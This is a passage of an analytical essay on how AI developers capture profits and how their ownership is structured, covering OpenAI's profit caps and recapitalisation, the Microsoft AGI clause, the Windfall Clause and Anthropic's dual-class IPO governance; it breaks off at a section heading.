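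Competition can hold down the price of AI even if one developer stays ahead. Suppose a rival's AI does a firm's bookkeeping for $4,200 a year, and the best AI avoids errors that would cost the firm another $2,000. The developer of the best AI can charge at most $6,200, however much the firm used to pay its bookkeepers. A developer's profit therefore depends on its advantage over the next best AI, not on how useful AI is.

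In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) argues that cheap models are already good enough to take most of the market. He compares prices per million output tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce: $0.87 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the end of May 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, were Chinese and open. Peterson also cites a July report in which open-weight models reached 29% of volume on Vercel, a cloud platform. Between June and July, the number of OpenAI tokens passing through Vercel nearly doubled, but their total value at published prices rose only about 15%.

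This evidence comes from services that make it easy to switch models, so their users probably care more about price than most customers do. It also leaves out open models that businesses run on their own computers, so it understates their share. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, even though customers could have bought far cheaper models. Its gross margin was reportedly over 80% before the costs of training and distribution, meaning that customers paid more than five times what it cost to serve them. Sellers of commodities don't earn margins that high, but a developer has to keep paying for training to stay ahead of cheaper models, so gross margin is a poor guide to eventual profit.

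Graylin also warns that a company can be right about a technology and still be a terrible investment. The share price of Cisco, which made internet equipment, fell by at least 86% after March 2000 and didn't recover until December 2025, although its revenue kept growing. I think this example shows the danger of overpaying more than the danger of competition.

### Who profits from scarce computing power

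If customers want more AI than the world's chips can run, even identical models can sell for much more than they cost to run, just as identical hotel rooms become expensive during a festival. Whoever controls the computing power then gets the profit.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows the company going from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss in the third quarter of 2026. With the same revenue but without the $5 billion of spending on short-term compute, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, or 26% of revenue. That is close to the lower of the two margins in Peterson's calculations, although operating profit isn't the same as cash. But Anthropic presumably needed the extra computing power to earn some of that revenue, so 26% is too high.

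Long-term contracts can bring more of this profit to the developer. If Anthropic has fixed the price of its computing power and the market price then rises, Anthropic keeps the difference. If the market price falls, it has to compete with rivals that pay less. Anthropic at one point had $518 billion in computing commitments, about 80% of which it either could not cancel or had to pay for even if it didn't use the capacity. Its shareholders are therefore betting both that AI will be useful and that computing power will stay scarce.

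### A lead that compounds

A developer with the best AI might use it to build even better AI and escape the commodity problem. The value of its lead depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every year and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The price limit from the bookkeeping example would then hardly matter for difficult work such as designing medicines, though it would still apply to bookkeeping, where customers would soon have all the capability they need.

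The lead might not need to last long. If an AI were worth $10 trillion a year to its users, a developer that kept 30% of that value for six months would earn $1.5 trillion, as much as Anthropic was worth at its offering price.

Customers would have to adopt the AI very quickly, though. In a study Graylin helped conduct of 51 companies that had adopted AI, 77% of the hardest problems were matters such as managing change, cleaning up data and redesigning how people worked. Some of the companies took years, by which time rivals could offer the same thing. Leads have also been short so far. In 2025, the top model on a leaderboard run by the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month. But that was before AI did much of the research itself, so it is weak evidence about a lead that compounds.

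### Owning the businesses that use AI

Persuading customers to use AI is slow, and a developer could avoid it by using the AI itself. If its models discover a medicine, it could sell the medicine or take a royalty on sales instead of charging for tokens. Teece notes that patents protect new chemical products better than most inventions, so a developer might keep an unusually large share of a drug's value. It would also have to pay for clinical trials, or share the profits with a company that did.

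Peterson found several early steps in this direction. Anthropic bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, and OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT businesses. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing deals and payment based on results. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales.

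Service businesses would have to become enormous to make much difference. The consulting company Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI would need in year ten. Services also tend to have lower margins. A developer that received half of all spending on AI and kept 15% of that share as cash would keep less cash than one that received a fifth and kept 40%.

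Some customers will also prefer to develop their own AI. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI's models in 2025 because it needed models built for its own robots. I expect more companies would do the same if their AI supplier started competing with them.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, gave investors a much more optimistic picture when it filed to list its shares in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the filing put the company's total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. AI made up $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for business applications and $2.4 trillion for infrastructure. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) explains that a total addressable market is the most a company could earn if it won every possible customer.

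Graylin points out that the world spends only $5 trillion or $6 trillion a year on software and IT. He concludes that most of the $22.7 trillion must come from the wages of office workers whom AI would replace, and he puts those wages at about $30 trillion worldwide. But those wages are what employers pay for the work now, and employers would pay much less once several developers offered AI that could do it. The alchemist in Nordhaus's title makes the same mistake by assuming that gold will keep its price once people can make it from lead.

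In the bookkeeping example, the developer's revenue is $5,000, or 5% of the $100,000 addressable market. If the same ratio applied to all $22.7 trillion, developers would together earn about $1.1 trillion. If OpenAI and Anthropic had no other competitors, that would cover the revenue they need at their November valuations under the most favorable assumptions. But it is only about a quarter of the $4.2 trillion they need at a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin.

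PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* interprets the filing as an argument that the AI economy will reward owners of energy, networks and chips more than sellers of software. This is close to Teece's view, and the $2.4 trillion infrastructure market may well prove more profitable than the applications market.

### What a buyer of shares is betting on

Suppose AI brings benefits of $50 trillion a year by 2036, roughly two fifths of today's world output. If developers keep 2.2% of that as cash and three of them share it equally, each gets $367 billion. That is about what Anthropic needs in year ten to justify its May valuation at a 15% discount rate. Even with benefits this large, someone who bought at that price would earn about 15% a year. For the same return, a buyer at November's offer price would need Anthropic to make about $570 billion. If developers kept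 10% instead of 2.2%, each would get $1.7 trillion, and both buyers would earn well over 15% a year.

An AI share is therefore a bet on how much of AI's value developers keep, and which developers keep it, at least as much as on how powerful AI becomes. A founder who is more confident than the market about the technology alone has a weaker reason to hold than it seems, because they could sell some shares and buy assets that should gain value whichever developer wins, such as land, power stations, chip makers or companies that use AI well. A founder has the best reason to hold if they know why competitors won't catch up.

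If developers keep little of AI's value, a few AI companies are also less likely to end up owning most of the world, because customers would receive much of the gain as cheaper goods and services. But even 2.2% of $50 trillion is $1.1 trillion a year for the shareholders of three companies. And what developers fail to keep won't necessarily reach the public. Chip makers and landowners could capture the profits instead, and in the growth model of Trammell and Korinek, workers' share of income falls towards zero whoever owns the machines.

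## Contracts that cap or redirect investors' returns

An ordinary shareholder receives the same percentage of a company's profits however large they become, but OpenAI's first investors accepted a capped return, which stops once an investor has received a fixed multiple of the investment. By 2018 OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept the residual claim, the right to everything left over after the capped claims.

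### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Employees' stakes were capped too. OpenAI negotiated each cap individually in advance, and expected later investors to accept lower caps because they were taking less risk. Microsoft, which invested a few months later, was not in the round with the 100-fold cap (Fortune, 2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

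Investors and employees came first in the order of payments, up to their caps. The nonprofit came last, although it also had a capped stake of its own. It had received that stake in 2019 in return for assets it transferred to the subsidiary, at a price based on an independent valuation, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). If all the capped claims added up to $100 billion, the money would divide like this:

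| Total that OpenAI pays out | Capped claims | Residual claim | Residual claim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | 90% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.9 trillion | 99% |

In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever, then at OpenAI, compared the company's capped equity to a bond. He said that once OpenAI had paid investors and employees what it owed them, the obligation would end and OpenAI would become a nonprofit again. He thought this could happen at about the time AI became capable enough to cause great economic disruption.

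OpenAI told its investors that it had no obligation to make a profit and might put all its income back into research. In that respect they were worse off than bondholders, who can sue over a missed payment. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another developer that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing.

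OpenAI warned investors that the role of money was uncertain after artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An investor who took this warning seriously gave up very little by accepting the cap, because a 100-fold return would probably require something close to AGI, and by then more money might not buy much.

### How long a cap takes to bind

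If an investment grows by a fraction g each year, and the cap starts at C times the investment and rises by a fraction h each year, the investment reaches the cap after

t = ln C / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

years. OpenAI's original cap was fixed, so h was zero. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rule so that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The table shows how much difference that makes to a 100-fold cap, if it rises from the day of the investment.

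| Yearly growth of the investment | Years to reach a fixed cap | Years to reach a cap rising 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 | 9 |
| 50% | 11 | 21 |
| 30% | 18 | 58 |
| 25% | 21 | 113 |
| 20% | 25 | never |

An investment that doubles every year reaches either cap within a decade. One that grows 25% a year, an excellent return for most investors, takes more than a century to reach the rising cap, so the nonprofit's residual claim is worth little to anyone alive today.

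Investors had a reasonable motive for wanting the change, because a fixed cap allows a lower yearly return the longer they wait. A 100-fold return is 58% a year if it comes after 10 years, 26% after 20 years and 17% after 30. During explosive growth, investors with logarithmic utility might require about 31% a year, which a fixed 100-fold cap would rule out if they had to wait more than 17 years. A cap that starts at 100-fold and rises 20% a year allows up to 51% a year even after 20 years.

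### Who gets the extreme outcomes

A cap can look generous and still give away most of an investment's expected value. This depends on how likely extreme returns are. Suppose the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is

x^(−α)

for any x above 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and a smaller α makes extreme returns more likely. The average return is α/(α − 1) times the investment. The part of that average that lies above a cap C is

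∫ x^(−α) dx from C to ∞ = C^(1 − α) / (α − 1)

Dividing this by the average return gives the share of expected value above the cap, C^(1 − α)/α.

| α | Chance of exceeding 100 times | Expected value above a 100-fold cap | Expected value above a sixfold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 57% | 76% |
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 33% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 7% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 8% |

(In this distribution nobody loses money, which is unrealistic. But adding a chance of total failure would shrink every payoff in the same proportion, so the last two columns would stay the same.)

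In the first row, returns have less than a 1% chance of exceeding the cap, but the returns above the cap make up more than half of the expected value. An investor who accepts those assumptions should pay 43% as much for a capped claim as for an uncapped one.

The cap offers an explanation for why a founder who believes in transformative AI would sell to people who don't. Buyers who think α is 2 give up only 0.5% of the value they expect, while a nonprofit that thinks α is 1.1 keeps 57% of the value it expects. Each side gets the outcomes it considers likely. If the nonprofit sold ordinary shares instead, it would have to sell the extreme outcomes at the buyers' low estimate of their value.

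A cap also weakens the preference for reckless plans that Miller worried about, though only among investors who expect to reach their caps. An investor who has nearly reached the cap gains almost nothing from a gamble that might multiply profits tenfold, and could lose a lot.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

The cap lasted six years. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI said that many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because the structure didn't offer them traditional, easily understood equity. Those who did invest did so on the condition that OpenAI would soon change it.

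OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, swapped its capped and residual claims for ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at that date as 26% for the Foundation, worth about $130 billion, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. All held the same kind of stock, with no caps on returns. If OpenAI ever pays out $10 trillion, a 26% owner will get $2.6 trillion, compared with $9.9 trillion under the residual claim in the example above. If it pays out only $100 billion, that owner will get $26 billion, compared with nothing under the residual claim.

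The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued no more shares, it would have to be worth over $5 trillion. The further the price is above the threshold when the warrant expires, the more equity the Foundation gets. For example, suppose the warrant lets the Foundation buy shares equal to 10% of the company's stock at ten times the 2025 price. If the price has risen twentyfold, each share is worth twice what the Foundation must pay for it, so the warrant is worth as much as 5% of the stock. If the price has risen 100-fold, the warrant is worth as much as 9%.

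OpenAI has said only that the additional equity under the warrant would be "significant", a vagueness Mowshowitz complains about in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing, according to which the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, the standard formula for pricing options implies that it covers very roughly a tenth to a quarter as many shares as OpenAI then had, assuming a 4.5% interest rate and annual share-price volatility of 40% to 60%. In the most extreme outcomes, the Foundation would then own between 33% and 41% of OpenAI before dilution from other share sales, which is well above 26% but far below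 what a residual claim would have given it.

The warrant's timing is awkward too. It depends on the share price in 2040, so a company that boomed in the early 2030s and then lost its lead would owe the Foundation nothing extra. If AI transforms the economy by 2035, the extra shares will arrive five years after the disruption they might have helped soften.

By late 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft probably owned less of OpenAI than the 26% and 27% that *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gives. OpenAI sold $122 billion of new shares in March, about 14% of the enlarged company, and another $11 billion in the autumn. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of them, their stakes had fallen to about 22% and 23%. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's shares would have been worth about $276 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held one of the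 largest individual stakes, which he testified in May was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft's contract also limited its returns in extreme outcomes. From 2019, its commercial rights covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, so OpenAI's biggest commercial partner would not have access to AGI itself if OpenAI succeeded in building it.

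*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over seven years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely for a contract worth billions. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion. This largely weakened the clause, because OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until it had the means to pay those investors in full.

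OpenAI would still gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from disputing it, so in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI said it would also keep paying Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that OpenAI's new funding did not change these terms.

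Two months later the companies changed these terms. Under an amendment Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until the end of 2030, whether or not it builds AGI by then, but the payments will stop if they reach a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Microsoft has exchanged a claim that AGI might have ended for shares whose returns are no longer capped and which would gain most from AGI.

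### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

Critics of the recapitalisation say that profits meant for charitable purposes will now go to investors, founders and staff (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit had owned most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion and kept about a quarter.

Whether he is right depends on the caps, and on when OpenAI would have paid out. Consider a company with a 50% chance of paying out nothing, a 40% chance of payouts worth $500 billion in today's money and a 10% chance of payouts worth $3 trillion. Its expected value is $500 billion, the same as OpenAI's valuation at the time. Let the caps total $300 billion at the start, and let investors discount the future at 10% a year. The residual claim is then worth this much of the company:

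| When the company pays out | Residual claim if caps are fixed | Residual claim if caps rise 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 70% | 70% |
| After 10 years | 88% | 46% |
| After 20 years | 96% | 26% |

The present value of a fixed cap falls the longer investors wait to be paid, which helps the nonprofit, but a cap that rises 20% a year gains present value at a 10% discount rate, so waiting hurts the nonprofit. On these invented numbers, the Foundation's 26% was a fair swap for its old claim if the caps were rising and investors would have waited about 20 years for their money. If they would have waited ten, the old claim was worth much more than the 26%. Counting the warrant at its value in the tax filing brings the Foundation's new holdings to about 31% of the company, still well short of 46%.

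An outside bid also suggested a higher price for the nonprofit's assets. In February 2025, a lawyer for Elon Musk sent OpenAI a letter of intent from a group offering $97.4 billion for all of them (Toberoff, 2025). At OpenAI's most recent valuation of $157 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth only $41 billion. But OpenAI called the bid a sham by a competitor, and Musk's group was bidding for control of OpenAI as well as its profits.

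The OpenAI Foundation still has control of the company, so nobody owed it payment for giving up control. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. The company also needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission or agree to a sale.

OpenAI's best defence is that the Foundation's old claim was a large share of a company that couldn't raise enough money. Like a founder selling shares, the Foundation gained if the company's value rose enough to make up for its smaller share. If the old claim was worth 46% of the company and the new holdings 31%, the change had to make OpenAI at least 48% more valuable than it would otherwise have been. That is plausible for a developer that investors were threatening to abandon. OpenAI's share price roughly doubled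 over the following year, but Anthropic's rose much faster without any such change, so the new structure may have contributed little to the increase.

The Foundation also gets money sooner. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, in *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on helping society cope with AI. A residual claim pays nothing until OpenAI has paid everyone else, so it is of little use to a nonprofit that wants to cure diseases in the 2020s. Someone who thinks early grants do far more good than late ones might accept a quarter of the company instead of half.

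The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the deal and did not object. Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the announcement gives no value for the residual claim, and California's agreement not to object relies on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. The Foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but nearly all its members would also sit on the board of the company on the other side of the deal.

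People who expect transformative AI have more reason to think the nonprofit was underpaid, because its residual claim was valuable mostly in extreme outcomes. Someone who expects OpenAI to become a large but ordinary software company should think the nonprofit did well. OpenAI's mission assumes transformative AI, so it is odd that its board accepted a deal that makes more sense if the company turns out to be ordinary. The board might have been desperate for capital.

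### The Windfall Clause

A developer can redirect extreme profits without capping any particular investor's returns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Donations would be calculated in brackets, like income tax, based on a company's profits as a share of world output, so that inflation and ordinary economic growth don't trigger donations.

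| Part of yearly profits | Fraction the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. The 1% bracket is mainly meant to test whether the company will pay when the sums are still small.

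The clause is much milder than OpenAI's cap, which gave the nonprofit every dollar above a certain point. It never takes more than half of an extra dollar, so shareholders always gain from higher profits. Anthropic would need to make $367 billion in year ten to justify its May valuation. At today's world output of about $125 trillion, a developer that made that much in a year would donate $2.4 billion, and one that made $1.7 trillion would donate about $101 billion, or 6%. A buyer of Anthropic's shares could accept the clause and still pay about the same price.

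A company might sign because the promise is cheap when a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards would cost a company about $649 million in 2019, though the 10% discount rate they mention gives a figure closer to $1 billion. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor in 2015, gave $414 million in that year alone. Signing could show that a developer was serious about sharing AI's benefits, and people who lost their jobs to AI might be less inclined to support drastic measures against it.

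The legal argument for the clause also rests on its low expected cost. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts let them give money to charity if it might benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the directors knew when they made it. The paper compares the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation of the company was $100 million. The options eventually earned him over $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay if anyone had foreseen it in 2005, but the grant was reasonable because such a gain seemed so unlikely.

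By the same reasoning, the clause becomes harder to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises twentyfold, and shareholders have a better case for objecting. Developers in 2026 have already lost much of the advantage of promising early.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend the clause as an alternative to taxing windfall profits, which many people would prefer. They argue that a few companies can sign a contract much sooner than a legislature can pass a large tax reform, and that the money could go to people in any country, including call-centre workers in Manila, whom an American tax on an American developer would do little to help. They accept that a tax might be better, and would let the clause reduce a company's donations if taxes were also high.

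They also worry that companies would find ways around the clause. Profit is easy to shift or reduce. A developer could put its most valuable business in a company that hadn't signed, or spend its income on research and report hardly any profit, as OpenAI told its first investors it might do. During explosive growth, a developer could spend its income this way in good faith, because reinvesting everything would probably be the best use of the money. A clause based on the company's market value would be harder to avoid, though it might force the company to hand over shares instead of cash.

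### Whether such promises last

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes how the best plan can change after a promise is made, so that people who foresee the change don't trust the promise. For example, a government promises patents to encourage invention, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it. With a profit cap, investors are the ones with a reason to break the promise later, because they accept the cap when it costs them little and have every reason to attack it when it starts to cost them a lot.

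OpenAI's record fits this pattern quite well. The caps on new investments fell while OpenAI was a research lab with distant prospects. After ChatGPT made it valuable, the caps reportedly started to rise, and then OpenAI removed them. This didn't break an absolute promise, because OpenAI said in 2019 that it might change the arrangements as the world changed. The nonprofit also got something in return.

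The cap was easy to remove because investors wanted it gone, the nonprofit's board needed their money, and the people who might have benefited from returns above the cap had no vote. The AGI clause ended in the same way, as soon as both companies that had signed it preferred a different arrangement.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but an outsider could object. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after pressure from Delaware and California, and the nonprofit kept control. The protection is incomplete because the Foundation's board can still choose to give up its special shares. California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change that removes those shares' power over the business's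 board, but not to an automatic veto.

The incentive to break a promise grows with the sum at stake, so the largest payments are the least reliable. This matters a great deal when most of a promise's value lies in rare outcomes. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, for example, 57% of expected value lies above a 100-fold cap and would go to the nonprofit. If investors honour the cap for returns up to 1,000-fold but overturn it for larger ones, which occur in only about one case in 2,000, the nonprofit's share of expected value falls from 57% to 8%.

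Unlike the rival countries in Forethought's example, companies have to answer to courts, which can enforce these contracts as long as the courts remain more powerful than the companies. No AI developer is close to escaping the courts yet, so the more immediate threat to these contracts is that the parties lawfully renegotiate them.

Handing over shares early is one defence. The OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares would give it less of an extremely large profit than its residual claim would have, but they may be harder to take away. Microsoft and the other investors own the same kind of stock, so they would also lose from a change that cheated all its holders. A developer that wanted a Windfall Clause to last could likewise give an independent foundation warrants on its shares now, while they are cheap. The foundation would then own property that it had reason to hire lawyers to defend. It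 would need directors with no stake in the developer and no seat on its board. The OpenAI Foundation has few such directors.

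## Selling shares while keeping control

OpenAI's first investors accepted a limit on how much they could earn. A company can instead sell shares with full cash-flow rights but limited voting rights. This suits a founder who is happy to sell part of the profits but fears losing control of the company.

Suppose a founder owns 55% of a company worth $100 billion and values control of it at $10 billion. Investors offer $28 billion for new shares that will make up 20% of the company, and with their money the company will be worth $140 billion. The founder's stake would shrink to 44% but rise in value from $55 billion to $61.6 billion. If every share has one vote, the founder would lose the majority and turns the offer down, because the $6.6 billion gain is less than the $10 billion value of control. If the new shares have no votes but still earn a fifth of the profits, the founder keeps control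 and accepts.

In general, if s is the founder's stake before the sale and B the value they put on control, a sale that costs them control pays only if

s × (1 − d) × V₁ > s × V₀ + B

Separate share classes remove B from the right-hand side, so the founder sells in more cases.

Companies have two main ways to let a founder sell shares while keeping control. They can give each of the founder's shares more than one vote, often ten, or issue the founder a special share with a fixed percentage of all votes. The table shows how many votes the founder has under each method if every other share has one vote.

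| Founder's stake | One vote per share | Ten votes for each founder's share | Special share with 50.1% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 51% |

With ten votes per share, the founder loses the majority of votes after selling down to one eleventh of the company, or about 9%. A founder who holds the special share could sell all their other shares and still win every vote.

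### What Anthropic sold in November 2026

Anthropic chose a special share to give its seven co-founders voting control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan. The title compares the plan to the one at Palantir, a software company whose three founders have a class of stock that can raise their combined votes to just under half of the total.

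Anthropic sold 1,103 million new Class A shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees. These totals are larger than those announced when the shares were priced because the banks running the sale used an option to buy 147 million more. Seven technology companies also bought 313 million Class N shares privately for $26 billion, also at $83 each.

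Those are two of the five classes that Anthropic's registration statement describes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
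| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. The shares sold to the public are about 6% of Anthropic, but since roughly a third of the company's stock is Class N, the public shares carry about 5% of the general vote. The founders can outvote all of Class A, and the filing warns Class A holders that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

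Before the offering, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Investors can no longer fill any board seat against the founders' wishes.

### Limits on the founders and the trust

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, it is voted in the same proportions as Class A, so the public would decide. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic can issue as many Class A shares as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1%, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

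Founders leave the joint company if they quit Anthropic, die or sell too many of their shares, and the other founders can remove one for misconduct or a similar cause. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, reports that founders "or their successors" count towards the minimum of three. If the final terms say the same, the joint company could keep control for many years after the original seven have left.

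The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, though Zinner notes that one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give advance notice of appointments to a committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee.

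The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its power comes almost entirely from choosing directors. In late October its four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good body for overseeing a company but not an AI safety body. That difference would matter if the trust ever had to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

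### If someone tried to buy Anthropic

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then a majority of shareholders' votes. The trust's directors could block a merger at the first step, and the founders could block it at the second. A bidder could avoid the board by buying shares directly from their owners, but even if it bought every Class A share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors.

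Public shareholders who wanted to accept a high offer would therefore need the agreement of both the founders and the trust's directors. The founders might demand a large premium. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about 9% of the company. Suppose control is worth $10 billion to them in total and they care only about their own money. A bidder who paid every shareholder the same price would have to offer about $108 billion more than Anthropic was worth. If the founders had already given away 80% of their shares, the premium would have to be about $540 billion.

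Some takeover defences would remain after the Class F share disappears. The board would then divide into three groups of directors, with only one group up for election each year, and the trust would still elect a majority of the board. If the trust's share were also gone, a bidder who won every vote would need at least two annual elections to replace most of a seven-member board.

### If safety required a costly delay

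Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a dangerous ability in a new model. Fixing it would delay the release by three months, and the news would cut the share price by 5%. Shareholders would lose $75 billion, including about $7 billion for the founders.

If Anthropic's executives want to delay, public shareholders can't vote to stop them, and a lawsuit would probably fail because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has already given up some revenue by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by not building image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

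The harder case is when the executives want to release the model and the trust's directors don't. Those directors are a majority of the full board, so they could order a delay or replace the chief executive, but they would first have to know about the danger. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. At OpenAI, an agreement with California explicitly allows a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit to halt a release.

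Investors without votes can also make a delay expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, Anthropic could still request $10 billion from Google after the November sale. A company with over $100 billion of new cash could manage without that money, but a developer that had spent its cash on chips might find revenue targets harder to ignore than a shareholder vote.

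### If the founders and the trust fell out

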